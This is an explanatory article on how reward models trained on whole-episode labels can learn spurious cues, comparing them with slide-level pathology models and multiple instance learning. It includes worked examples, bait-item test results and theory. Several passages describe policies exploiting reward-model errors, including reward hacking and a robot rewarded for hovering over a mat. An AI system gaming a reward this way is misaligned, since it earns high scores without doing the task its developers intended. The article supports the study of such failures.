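# Shortcut learning in reward models trained on episode-level labels

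## What is a reward model trained on labels for whole episodes, and what is a shortcut?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how good an AI system's behaviour is. Developers use its scores to train the system further, or to pick the best of several attempts. They train the reward model on examples of behaviour that have been judged, often with a single label for a whole attempt, or episode, such as "the robot succeeded" or "this answer was better than that one". The label doesn't show which steps made the attempt good or bad. If an irrelevant feature happens to be common in the good attempts, the reward model can learn to score that feature instead, which is called shortcut learning. The same problem has occurred in pathology, the study of diseased tissue, where some models trained on one label per microscope slide learned to detect signs of which hospital supplied the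 slide. It is less clear how much of the experience in pathology applies to reward models.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) introduces an open model that judges from video whether a robot carried out its instruction. The paper illustrates this with a robot arm's attempts to put a colourful ring on a wooden peg. Each attempt has one label, success or failure. An attempt counts as a failure if the arm drops the ring, puts it in the wrong place or stops too early.

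A person who sees a video labeled "success" knows at once that the ring's final position is the reason, but the label itself doesn't include this information. In the successful videos the ring ends up on the peg, and the gripper may also end up open and raised, the recording may be shorter, and most of the successful attempts may come from one afternoon with the blinds down. Any of these features could predict the label. Chen trained RoboJev on 52,598 episodes, each with one success label. RoboJev started as a general vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), and it receives the instruction along with the video. Both facts make it less likely to rely on some of the wrong features, but they don't rule it out.

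### Trajectories, rewards and returns

A trajectory, or episode, is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. For the robot, a state might be a camera image with the positions of the joints, and an action a command to the motors. A step reward is a number for one state and the action taken in it. The return is the total of the step rewards over the trajectory. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor; the losses below leave it out.)

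An episode-level label is one score, success mark or preference for a whole trajectory, with no labels on its steps. Working out which steps produced the result is the credit assignment problem. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) describe rewards for full episodes as the standard choice in many applications of reinforcement learning to robots. In simulation, they found that robots that learned from a predicted progress score, either continuous or on a five-point scale, did nearly as well as robots that learned from the true reward, while those that learned from a predicted success-or-failure mark did significantly worse. A finer label evidently helps, although it is still one number for the whole video.

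A reward model is mainly used to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) by trial and error so that it collects more reward. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses its robot reward model to learn from stored recordings, filter demonstrations before another system imitates them, and detect failures. Reinforcement learning is the most demanding of these uses because the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake.

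Developers therefore care a great deal about a reward model's accuracy on episodes kept out of training. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between this held-out accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy across three simulated tasks. This is good evidence that a more accurate reward model usually trains a better robot. But the reward models compared were mostly the same model at different stages of training, and the held-out episodes came from the same simulated tasks, so the result has little bearing on cues that work in the recordings and later stop working.

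### Two ways to fit a reward model

When the label is a number, a common approach is to make the predicted step rewards add up to it. Write G for the label on a trajectory, and r(sₜ, aₜ) for the reward that the model predicts for state sₜ and action aₜ at step t. Training then minimises the squared gap, averaged over the labelled trajectories:

loss = average of ( G − Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) )²

In *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the loss as the squared difference between an episode's label and the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps. If a successful episode has the label 1 and the model predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 for its four steps, the sum is 0.9 and the squared error is 0.01. The error would be the same if the model predicted 0.9 for the first step and 0 for the others. Ren and colleagues call the problem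 ill-posed because there are far fewer labels than steps. Some models don't predict step rewards. RoboJev, for example, reads the whole episode and outputs one probability of success.

When the label is a preference between two trajectories, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. Let R(A) and R(B) be the sums of the predicted step rewards over trajectories A and B. The model gives the probability that a judge prefers B as

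P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / ( exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) )

The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 50% if they are equal, about 73% if B leads by 1, and about 95% if B leads by 3. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) gives the training objective, which is to choose the reward function that maximises the product of these probabilities over all the recorded preferences. In practice, programmers minimise the negative logarithm of the product, which selects the same reward function.

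*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The human judges compared clips of one to two seconds rather than whole episodes. A short clip contains fewer moments that could explain the judge's preference, but each label still covered many frames.

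### Why a score for a chatbot's answer is an episode-level label

Companies that build chatbots train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. The chatbot produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice of token affects what follows. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) therefore treats one prompt with one answer as a complete episode and assigns the reward to the whole answer.

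*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and the answer has a 10 where the 8 should be. A judge who compares this answer with a correct list will prefer the correct list, but the recorded preference will not mark the 10 as the error. Standard training also uses the reward model's score at the last token and discards its outputs at all earlier tokens.

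Nikulkov measured how accurately those discarded outputs identify the better of two answers. In one typical case, a reward model built on the language model Qwen3 8B picked the better answer 90.3% of the time from its final scores, but only 52.0% of the time from its scores halfway through, where guessing would give 50%. When Nikulkov added terms to the loss that tie the earlier scores to the final one, halfway accuracy rose to 74.3% with the same preference data. The first halves therefore did contain useful information, but the ordinary loss had not trained the model to produce meaningful scores before the end.

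For mathematics and other work with checkable results, developers may use an outcome reward model, which learns from whether a whole answer was correct. Many versions predict correctness at every token, but in training every token gets the same label as the whole answer, so a valid line in a failed solution is labeled "incorrect". A process reward model instead learns from separate labels on individual steps.

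### Shortcuts, noise and overfitting

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues named shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to measure, so it fails when that correlation no longer holds.

In one toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy falls to chance when the arrangement changes, because it has learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The training data therefore did not favor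 the rule that people intended over the others.

Learning a shortcut is different from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples, so it does badly on new examples from the same source. The usual precaution of testing on a randomly held-out part of the data detects overfitting but not a shortcut, because the held-out part contains the same correlation between the cue and the label. To detect a shortcut, you have to test on data where that correlation doesn't hold, which requires some idea of what the cue might be.

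Random label noise is also different from a shortcut. People who compare video clips sometimes press the wrong button, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a judge answers at random. These mistakes favour no particular feature of the behaviour, so they tend to average out with enough labels. Shortcuts do not average out, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets usually contain many of them. For example, if a judge consistently prefers longer answers, length really does predict the label, however many labels are collected. Noise can still add to the problem, as Tien and colleagues found that noisy preferences can make a reward model rely more on the wrong features.

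Many shortcuts come from confounders, which are features that correlate with the label because of how the data arose. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. In robot data, the length of a recording can also be a confounder. Liang and colleagues therefore cut both videos in every comparison to eight frames, so that their model could not use length as a stand-in for quality.

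### AUC

Studies of shortcuts often report the AUC, or "area under the curve", where the curve plots true positives against false positives as the threshold for a positive verdict moves. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (*LxCIM*, 2025). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Chen tested RoboJev on 111 successful and 157 failed attempts by a robot model that also appears in RoboJev's training data. Pairing every success with every failure gives 17,427 pairs. RoboJev's AUC of 0.993 means that it scored the failure higher than the success in only about 120 of them.

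An AUC can also fall below 0.5. At 0 the ranking is perfectly reversed, but as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out, the model still separates the two classes completely. AUCs below 0.5 are useful for finding shortcuts. Suppose a cue goes with success in the training data, and an experimenter builds a test in which it goes with failure. A model that relied on the cue alone would score close to 0, rather than the 0.5 or so expected from a model that had learned nothing.

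Results on new data are harder to interpret when nobody has controlled the cue. RoboJev's AUC fell to 0.890 on 459 episodes from laboratories and robots outside its robot training data. A shortcut could explain the drop, but the new videos may also be harder. The original vision-language model, before any training on the robot episodes, fell almost as far, from 0.979 to 0.900. The improvement from training on robot labels did not carry over from the familiar robot to the others, and the scores do not show whether it came from a shortcut or from legitimate knowledge of that robot.

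### Slides, bags and attention

A whole-slide image is a digital scan of a tissue section. These scans are too large for an ordinary image classifier, so researchers cut them into small square tiles. *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology* (Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues, 2024), for example, used tiles 256 pixels wide from scans of lymph nodes. The label for each slide records whether the tissue contains cancer that has spread, but not which tiles show it.

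Learning from such labels is called multiple instance learning. The slide is a bag, its tiles are the instances, and only the bag has a label. In the classic version, a bag is positive if at least one of its instances is positive, just as a slide is cancerous if any part of it is. A trajectory is also a bag, with its steps as the instances. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) builds reward models on this basis.

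A model of this kind has to combine thousands of tiles into one prediction. It could take a plain average, but a small tumour would then disappear among the healthy tiles. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed a weighted average with weights that the model learns. A neural network first turns each tile k into a list of numbers, the instance vector hₖ. A second, smaller network gives each tile a raw score eₖ. The model converts the raw scores into attention weights aₖ, which are all positive and sum to 1, and uses them to form a single vector z for the bag:

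z = Σₖ aₖ hₖ,  where aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

If a slide had three tiles with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the bag vector z would come mostly from the first tile. Combining tiles by weight in this way is called attention pooling, and researchers often display the weights as a heat map over the slide to show which regions counted most. A final classifier then predicts the slide's label from z.

Ilse and colleagues hoped that the tiles that make a slide positive would get the high weights, and they presented the weights as a proxy for tile labels. The proxy is loose because a weight sets only how much a tile contributes to z, and the final classifier may treat that contribution as evidence for or against cancer. The training loss also depends only on the slide's label, so if someone had marked most of the cancerous slides with a pen, high weights on the ink could fit the labels as well as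 high weights on the tumour.

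## How closely does learning from episode labels match learning from slide labels?

Early and colleagues worked out the comparison in detail. Fitting step rewards to a return is already a multiple instance learning problem, and the terms match one for one:

| Multiple instance learning | Pathology | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | Whole-slide image | Trajectory |
| Instance | Tile | State and action at one step |
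| Bag label | Does the slide contain cancer? | Return |
| Instance label, hidden during training | Does this tile contain cancer? | Reward for this step |

Because of this match, researchers can apply methods from one field to the other with few changes. Models trained in the two fields can still fail in different ways.

### Four reward models

The usual reward model scores every step separately, as if the judge forgot each moment before seeing the next. Early and colleagues dropped this assumption by adding a hidden state, a running memory m that changes with each step:

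mₜ₊₁ = δ(mₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

G = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, mₜ₊₁)

The memory can represent a fact missing from the recorded state, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, or something in the judge's mind, such as a bad mood after a clumsy start. Training has to recover the reward function r, the update rule δ and the starting memory from the returns alone.

The comparison covers four networks. The simplest, the Instance Space NN, has no memory. It scores each step separately and adds up the scores. The other three use an LSTM, a type of network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next.

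The Embedding Space LSTM predicts the return from its memory at the end of the trajectory. It doesn't predict step rewards during training, so the researchers calculated them afterwards as the change in its predicted return from one step to the next. *RUDDER* (2018), an earlier method for delayed rewards, does the same. The Instance Space LSTM predicts a reward at every step, and training compares the sum of these rewards with the label. The last network adds a skip connection, which passes the current step's details straight to the part that predicts the reward, so the memory only has to store the past.

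### Correct totals from wrong steps

The experiments used five simulated tasks. In the Key task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps and receives a reward of 1 for each step in a treasure zone, but only after visiting a key zone. The reward model receives only the agent's position as input. In the Timer task, the reward for each step in the treasure zone is -1 for the first 50 steps and 1 after that. The other three tasks involve a moving treasure, a treasure that gives more reward the longer the agent has charged up, and a lunar lander that must sit on its pad for 50 steps and then take off and hover.

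An "oracle", the true reward function, supplied the return for every trajectory. The researchers trained each network ten times per task. These are the average squared errors on held-out trajectories for two of the tasks:

| Model | Key: return | Key: step reward | Timer: return | Timer: step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance Space NN (no memory) | 7.764 | 0.011 | 130.8 | 0.217 |
| Embedding Space LSTM | 0.360 | 0.010 | 3.151 | 101.8 |
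| Instance Space LSTM | 0.488 | 0.002 | 7.313 | 0.263 |
| LSTM with skip connection | 0.391 | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.073 |

On the Key task, the Embedding Space LSTM predicted returns best, though its lead over the skip-connection model is well within the margin of error. Its error on step rewards was about ten times that of the skip-connection model. It predicted step rewards hardly better than the network without memory, whose return error was more than twenty times as high. On the Timer task, its return error was about one-fortieth that of the network without memory, but its step-reward error was hundreds of times higher. Its step-reward errors varied a lot between repeats on both tasks, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

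The subtraction explains how this can happen. Suppose the true rewards for four steps are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the model's predicted returns after each step are 3, −2, 5 and 1. The step rewards are then 3, −5, 7 and −4, which add up to the correct total of 1. Each intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, so any error in it cancels. The label therefore constrains only the final prediction. Ordinary training similarly left the halfway scores in Nikulkov's experiment close to chance. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, warns more generally that performance on bags is not representative of performance on instances.

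Predicting rewards during training helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the lunar lander task, the true rewards are never negative, yet some networks predicted many negative rewards and offset them with positive predictions that were too large. Early and colleagues changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions, and reported results for only the five models, out of ten, with the lowest step-reward error. A developer with only human judgments of whole episodes couldn't measure that error to rank models, although most of the discarded models also had a conspicuously high return error.

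### How well the trained agents did

The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards and scored their behaviour with the oracle. Agents trained with the skip-connection model came closest to matching agents given the true reward and true hidden state, and did better than them on the Timer and lunar lander tasks. In the lunar lander task, the other two LSTM models almost never produced an agent that hovered.

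Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory, which the agents also received, was easier to use than the true hidden state, and that some errors in the reward may have guided learning by chance. The skip-connection model also tolerated bad labels. On nearly every measure, it did better than the network without memory did on clean labels until the researchers swapped at least 30% of the returns between trajectories.

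Labels on whole episodes can therefore teach useful step rewards, at least under favourable conditions. The labels were exact numbers from an oracle, with no human labellers. The researchers didn't plant a spurious cue, and in four of the tasks the model saw only two coordinates, so an accidental one was unlikely. They also balanced the data by outcome. In the Key task, half the trajectories reached the treasure with the key, a quarter found only the key and a quarter never found the key. Video from a real robot contains far more irrelevant detail and may not be balanced by outcome.

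### One cancerous tile or a sum of steps

Under the classic "any positive" rule, if a slide is healthy, none of its tiles can contain cancer, so the slide's label also gives the label of every tile. An episode's return can leave the reward at each step unknown. In the Timer task, a return of 0 could mean that the agent never touched the treasure, or that it stayed on the treasure throughout, losing 50 and then earning 50.

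Labels of success or failure don't fit the classic rule neatly either. *PPGuide* (Wang, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling to simulated robots and had to change the rule. It assumed that a successful run contains at least one action that decisively helped, and that a failed run contains at least one that ruined it. Every run therefore contains an important action, whereas a healthy slide contains no cancer.

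They picked the short stretches of a run whose attention weights were more than two standard deviations above the average. They labelled these as relevant to success or failure, depending on how the run ended, and trained a second classifier on the labels to steer the robot. Across eight tasks and two versions of the robot's policy, the change in success rate ranged from −2 to +12 percentage points and averaged about +5. These were the best results from a limited search over settings.

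The attention weights evidently held some useful information, but better steering doesn't establish that the selected moments caused the outcomes. Unselected stretches outnumbered selected ones more than tenfold, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model is discerning. This is weak evidence, because few stretches would exceed a cut-off so far above the average, whatever the model had learned. They acknowledge that the method could mistake an irrelevant but recurring feature for a relevant one, and they leave slowly developing failures to future work.

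Other methods make the step rewards add up to the bag's known total. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for automated bidding on advertisements, gives each step a share of that total, so the sum is always correct even if the shares are wrong.

Mathematical reasoning is a closer match to pathology. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) treat errors as the thing to detect in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, so one wrong step makes a solution wrong, just as one cancerous tile makes a slide positive. This rule fails when a solution reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Each instance is a prefix containing the question and all the steps so far.

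The last prefix contains the whole solution, so a model can predict the label from it and ignore the rest. This happened when they scored each solution by its most suspicious prefix. The predicted chance of an error stayed near zero until the final step and then jumped. They expect attention pooling to be prone to the same failure. Their remedy is a weighted average in which a prefix counts for more if its own predicted chance of error, pₜ, is higher:

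P(error) = Σₜ wₜ pₜ,  where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

A small α makes the average behave like a maximum. At α = 1, the value in the main experiments, no prefix can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another, so training affects all of them. Jia and colleagues tested the method on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution. Their larger model averaged 40.2 out of 100 on a score that combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, against 38.1 for the best method they compared it with. On Omni-MATH, one of the harder parts of the benchmark, it found the mistake in only 11% of the faulty solutions.

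They also prove that the true step labels give the lowest possible loss when α is small enough. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often any harmless instance appears in faulty solutions than in correct ones. A perfect shortcut, such as a harmless phrase that appeared only in faulty solutions, would break that assumption, and the labels would give the model no reason to treat the phrase as harmless.

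### Unordered tiles and ordered steps

Standard methods ignore the order of the instances in a bag. *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) describes the usual bag as a set of independent instances, and *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) states that shuffling them should not change the prediction. Shuffling the steps in the Key task, however, could change the return, because treasure reached before the key earns nothing.

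A reward model therefore needs some form of memory, which makes its mistakes harder to trace. In the basic attention model for slides, each tile's vector depends only on that tile, so ink on one tile can't change the vector for another. In a model with memory, a cue at step 3 can raise the predicted reward at step 80. Inspecting step 80 would show the high reward but not the cue that caused it.

A model with memory can also represent elapsed time. Early and colleagues' skip-connection model learned to do this in the Timer task, which was correct because the reward depended on elapsed time. If successful runs merely happened to be shorter, a similar network could use elapsed time as a shortcut.

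The bags differ in size too. A slide often has thousands of tiles, while the solutions Jia and colleagues studied typically had at most a few dozen steps. They say it is uncertain whether their weighted average would work on much larger bags.

### Absolute labels and comparisons

A pathologist's diagnosis applies to one slide, but many reward models learn from comparisons between two trajectories. Early and colleagues used numerical returns, which are easy to learn from, but they acknowledge that people find comparisons easier to give. Learning from comparisons would require a different loss, such as one based on the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses to fit rewards to preferences.

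The Bradley-Terry formula suggests that comparisons can remove some confounders. If a model adds 2 to the score of every trajectory from one laboratory, and both trajectories in each pair come from the same laboratory, the extra 2 cancels and learning it doesn't reduce the training loss. This cancellation doesn't happen when slides from many hospitals are labeled individually. It also doesn't happen for features that differ within a pair, such as answer length.

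The source of the pairs also matters. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains a model to predict how risky each action is, and avoids the problem of order by using whole trajectories as the instances. One bag holds trajectories known to be unsafe, the other holds trajectories from an unlabelled pool, and the model learns to give the unsafe bag a higher average predicted risk. If a share q of the pool is safe, a bag of K trajectories drawn from it contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ, or about 97% when q is 30% and K is 10. The resulting policies were 3.7 times better on the paper's safety measure than those from the best alternative. But if all the unsafe recordings came from one type of car, the model could separate the bags by the type of car just as well as by the driving.

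Comparisons can also work with the "any positive" rule. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents a failure detector for robots that learns to score the most suspicious step of a failed run above the most suspicious step of a successful one.

### Policies that respond to the model

A reward model's mistakes change the behaviour it has to judge next, so a misleading cue that was rare in the training data can become common. This doesn't happen in pathology, where the model's mistakes have no effect on the tissue in later slides.

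Work on multiple instance learning has only lightly tested how well its models hold up under optimisation. Jia and colleagues used their model to choose the best of up to 64 answers, which exploits the model's errors less than reinforcement learning does. They describe reinforcement learning with such models as susceptible to reward hacking, in which behaviour scores highly without achieving the goal. Wang and colleagues directly adjusted a robot's actions to raise their classifier's score. Stronger adjustments improved performance up to a point and then made it worse, perhaps because of errors in the classifier or because the adjustments disrupted a policy that already worked.

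Early and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, but they fitted each reward model only once, to a fixed set of trajectories. For the lunar lander, these trajectories came from agents that were still learning from the true reward. The reward model's training data therefore already included much of the behaviour that its own agents would later need to learn. Developers don't have this advantage when the true reward is unknown.

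## Why can a label for the whole episode teach the wrong cue?

A label for a whole episode constrains only the total reward the model predicts. Two reward functions can give the same total for every recorded episode and still reward different behaviours. More episodes of the same kind will not show which function is right.

### The cup and the mat

Suppose a robot should hold a cup, and it earns 1 for every step in which it does. Its arm also passes over a blue mat. The developers record three episodes and label each one with its total reward:

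| Episode | Steps holding the cup | Steps over the mat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| B | none | none | 0 |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |

Suppose the reward model gives c points for each step holding the cup and m points for each step over the mat. Each episode has equal numbers of these steps, n of each, so the model predicts a total of (c + m)n. The label is n, so the squared error is zero whenever c + m = 1. Rewarding only holding (c = 1, m = 0) fits the labels perfectly, but so does rewarding only the mat (c = 0, m = 1) or any weighted average of the two.

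Now suppose the arm hovers over the mat for five steps and never holds the cup. "Reward holding" gives this episode 0, which is correct. "Reward the mat" gives it 5, more than any episode in the training data, and an even mixture of the two gives it 2.5. A robot trained with "Reward the mat" would learn to hover over the mat.

Step labels would separate the two rules. In episode A, the true step rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, while the mat model predicts 1, 1, 0 and 0. Its total is right, but every step is wrong. Even labeling every second step would be enough, because at step 2 the arm is over the mat but earns no reward. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls this partial supervision. Developers often omit step labels because of the cost. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), an expert would have to judge 12 steps of legal reasoning instead of one final verdict.

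Since the labels don't favour either rule, the outcome depends on details of the training. If c and m both start at zero and the model learns by gradient descent (repeated small corrections that reduce the error), they receive identical corrections and both end at one half. If the mat is more conspicuous, so that its input value is 3 and the cup's is 1, the same procedure ends with 0.9 points for a step over the mat and 0.1 for a step holding the cup. A deep network is harder to predict, but how it weighs the two cues also depends on something other than the labels.

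### Only totals count

The same ambiguity exists for any two reward functions r and r′ whose differences cancel in every training episode:

Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) − r′(sₜ, aₜ) ] = 0

In the example, the difference is +1 at a step with only the cup, −1 at a step with only the mat, and 0 at a step with both or neither. Even a million more episodes with equal counts would not distinguish the two cues. One episode with one holding step, four mat steps and a label of 1 would do so, because c + 4m = 1 and c + m = 1 together give m = 0. Real labels are noisier, and such exceptions can be rare. If the counts differ by three in one episode in a thousand, the mat model's average squared error is only 0.009.

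Comparisons between episodes constrain the model even less, because they depend only on differences between totals and so can't detect an amount added to every total. Ren and Xie (2026) point out in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same amount to every total doesn't change which policy is best. But comparisons still can't separate the cup from the mat, because the gap between episodes A and B is 2(c + m) under every mixture.

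Wrong step rewards are not always harmful. A model that always rewards a successful grasp one step late still ranks all policies correctly if its totals are right for every possible episode. The danger is that a model's totals can be right on the recorded episodes but wrong on new ones.

Jia, Fang and colleagues had to choose the setting α in their weighted average for mathematical reasoning. They could not tell which value was best for locating mistakes from held-out solutions labeled only right or wrong, so they chose α on one part of ProcessBench, where the location of the first mistake is known.

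*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a model that writes out its reasoning about a solution before predicting whether the solution is correct. It uses information theory to give a lower bound on how much information that reasoning must contain about the individual steps. The bound is high when the outcome is hard to predict from the solution alone, the model's predictions are accurate, and the outcome depends closely on the steps. If a superficial feature of the solution predicts the outcome, the bound is lower, and the model can predict well without checking the steps.

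### A cue that step labels do not remove

Suppose the gripper has a lamp that lights up whenever it holds the cup. A model that rewards holding the cup and a model that rewards the lit lamp then give the same reward at every step, so even perfect step labels fit both. To tell them apart, the developers need an episode in which the lamp is on when the gripper isn't holding the cup, or off when it is.

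Step labels therefore help with cues, like the mat, that occur at different times from the rewarded behaviour. If a cue occurs at exactly the rewarded steps, someone has to change the data as well as the labels.

### A test with a bait item

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built a planted cue into artificial bags to find out which models would learn it. Each item is a list of 16 random numbers. Background items have numbers around 0. Positive items are either more spread out or centred on 1. Bait items have numbers very close to −10, so they are easy to recognise. The test works as follows:

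1. Every negative training bag contains one bait item and some background items.
2. Every positive training bag contains one to four positive items and some background items, but no bait.
3. A neural network trains on 100,000 of these bags, with labels only on the bags.
4. In the 10,000 test bags, the bait moves to the positive bags. The positive items stay where they were.

Two rules fit the training bags: "a bag is positive if it contains a positive item" and "a bag is positive unless it contains bait". The bait rule is easier to learn, but it violates the classic assumption of multiple instance learning that only the presence of something can make a bag positive. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 at test, because it has then learned a rule whose relationship to the label reverses between training and test.

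These are some of the results:

| Model | Design | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | Takes the highest item score | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | Infers item labels with a graphical model | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Attention-based pooling | Classifies a weighted average | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | Uses a transformer to combine items | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SIL | Gives every item its bag's label | 1.000 | 0.998 |

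The attention-based model that Ilse and colleagues proposed classified every test bag wrongly. Three other well-known designs, including TransMIL, did the same, and a fourth hardly learned the training data.

### How attention pooling learns an absence

In attention pooling, the final classifier receives only z, the weighted average of the item vectors. Suppose the network represents the bait as −1 and everything else as 0, and gives the bait a weight of 0.8. A bag with bait then has z = −0.8, and a bag without it has z = 0. The classifier can separate the two by labeling a bag positive when z is above −0.4.

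The model now predicts "positive" unless a bag contains the bait. At test, the positive bags contain the bait and score −0.8, while the negative bags score 0, so every positive bag ranks below every negative one. The attention weights can't prevent this, because they don't determine whether an item counts for or against the label. A heat map of a positive training bag wouldn't reveal the rule either, because the bait isn't in that bag.

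mi-Net scores each item separately and takes the highest score. Adding an item can raise the maximum or leave it unchanged, but never lower it, so bait cannot turn a positive bag negative. This protection works in only one direction. If an irrelevant item appeared in all the positive training bags and none of the negative ones, mi-Net could learn it as easily as any other model, and the "any positive" rule would not exclude it.

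Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, blame the unconstrained layer after pooling and propose a model that satisfies the rule by design. It passes all of Raff and Holt's tests. However, an earlier model without the constraint had the higher AUC on four of six medical image datasets, including 0.894 against 0.856 on CAMELYON16, a set of lymph-node slides. Dhrubo and colleagues consider such a model's advantage unfair because the model can use signals that the rule forbids. It's unclear from the scores alone whether the earlier model used those signals or was more flexible in legitimate ways.

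### What a pass or a failure means

Passing the bait test does not show that a model is valid in general. SIL passed even though it treats every item in a positive bag as positive, ignoring the rule that a single positive item is enough to make a bag positive. Raff and Holt therefore recommend using the test only to find faulty models.

The other two tests show how much the result depends on the data. In one, a bag is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item, and the same bait is available as a shortcut. This time, attention-based pooling learned the correct rule and scored 1.000 at test, while mi-Net scored 0.000. mi-Net takes the maximum over separate item scores, which is a poor way to check that both kinds are present.

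The remaining test also requires two kinds of item, but it changes how often they occur. Negative training bags contain one or two items of a single kind, while negative test bags contain 35 to 40. A model that has learned to count items instead of checking for both kinds will classify the negative test bags as positive. The AUC of attention-based pooling fell from 0.999 to 0.477. A reward model with this weakness might reward an agent for repeating half of a task many times, though Raff and Holt did not test reward models or agents.

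Failing the test also needs interpretation, because the absence of something can be legitimate evidence about an episode. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step holding the cup and loses 5 if it spills the contents. The absence of a spill then makes an episode better. A model that takes the highest step score can't represent this, because a spill would never lower the result. The constraint that protects mi-Net would therefore make many reward models worse. A fair test of reward models would move something known to be irrelevant, such as the mat, and leave real penalties in place. Raff and Holt's results show that attention pooling can learn an absence from bag labels, but evidence that reward models learn spurious cues has to come from other research, such as work on causal confusion in robot tasks.

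### The case for episode labels

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that episode labels are nearly as good as step labels under certain conditions. The cup-and-mat example therefore doesn't show that episode labels are useless without step labels.

They start with n recorded episodes of H steps each, labelled with their total rewards. They fit a reward function to the totals by least squares, the same method as in the cup example, and ask how far it misjudges a new policy π. Let J(π) be the policy's true average return and Ĵ(π) the average return that the fitted function predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

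| Ĵ(π) − J(π) | ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C × log(N/δ) / n )

N is the number of candidate reward functions, and the true one must be among them. Quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound. The developers can then fill in the missing step rewards with the fitted function and use any method designed for step-labelled recordings. The extra data needed compared with real step labels grows at most as a power of H. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that any advantage of step labels seen in practice probably comes from limitations of the algorithms, not from a lack of information in the episode labels.

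C measures coverage. For each state and action, divide how often the new policy reaches that state and takes that action by how often the recorded policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy does so in 40% of episodes and the recorded policy in 10%, the ratio for that state and action is 4.

C compares single steps rather than whole trajectories, which makes a great difference to the bound. Suppose there are two possible actions at each of 20 steps. The recorded policy chose between them with equal probability, and the new policy always takes the same one. The ratio is 2 for each step but 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole trajectory, so a bound based on whole trajectories would be useless here.

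### Why errors don't simply cancel

An error of +1 early in an episode and one of −1 later cancel out in the total, so it is surprising that a reward model can learn so much from totals. The proof relies on the Markov property, that what happens next depends on the current state and not on how the robot reached it.

Suppose many recorded episodes pass through the same state halfway, and the model overrates some of the first halves by 1 and underrates others by 1. The second halves don't depend on which first half came before, so the model's errors on them can't be matched to the first-half errors to cancel them. Many totals will be wrong, which least squares penalises. A model that fits the totals well must therefore have almost the same accumulated error on every common route to a given state. The remaining errors only shift reward between steps, and they also cancel for a new policy that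 stays within well-covered states and actions.

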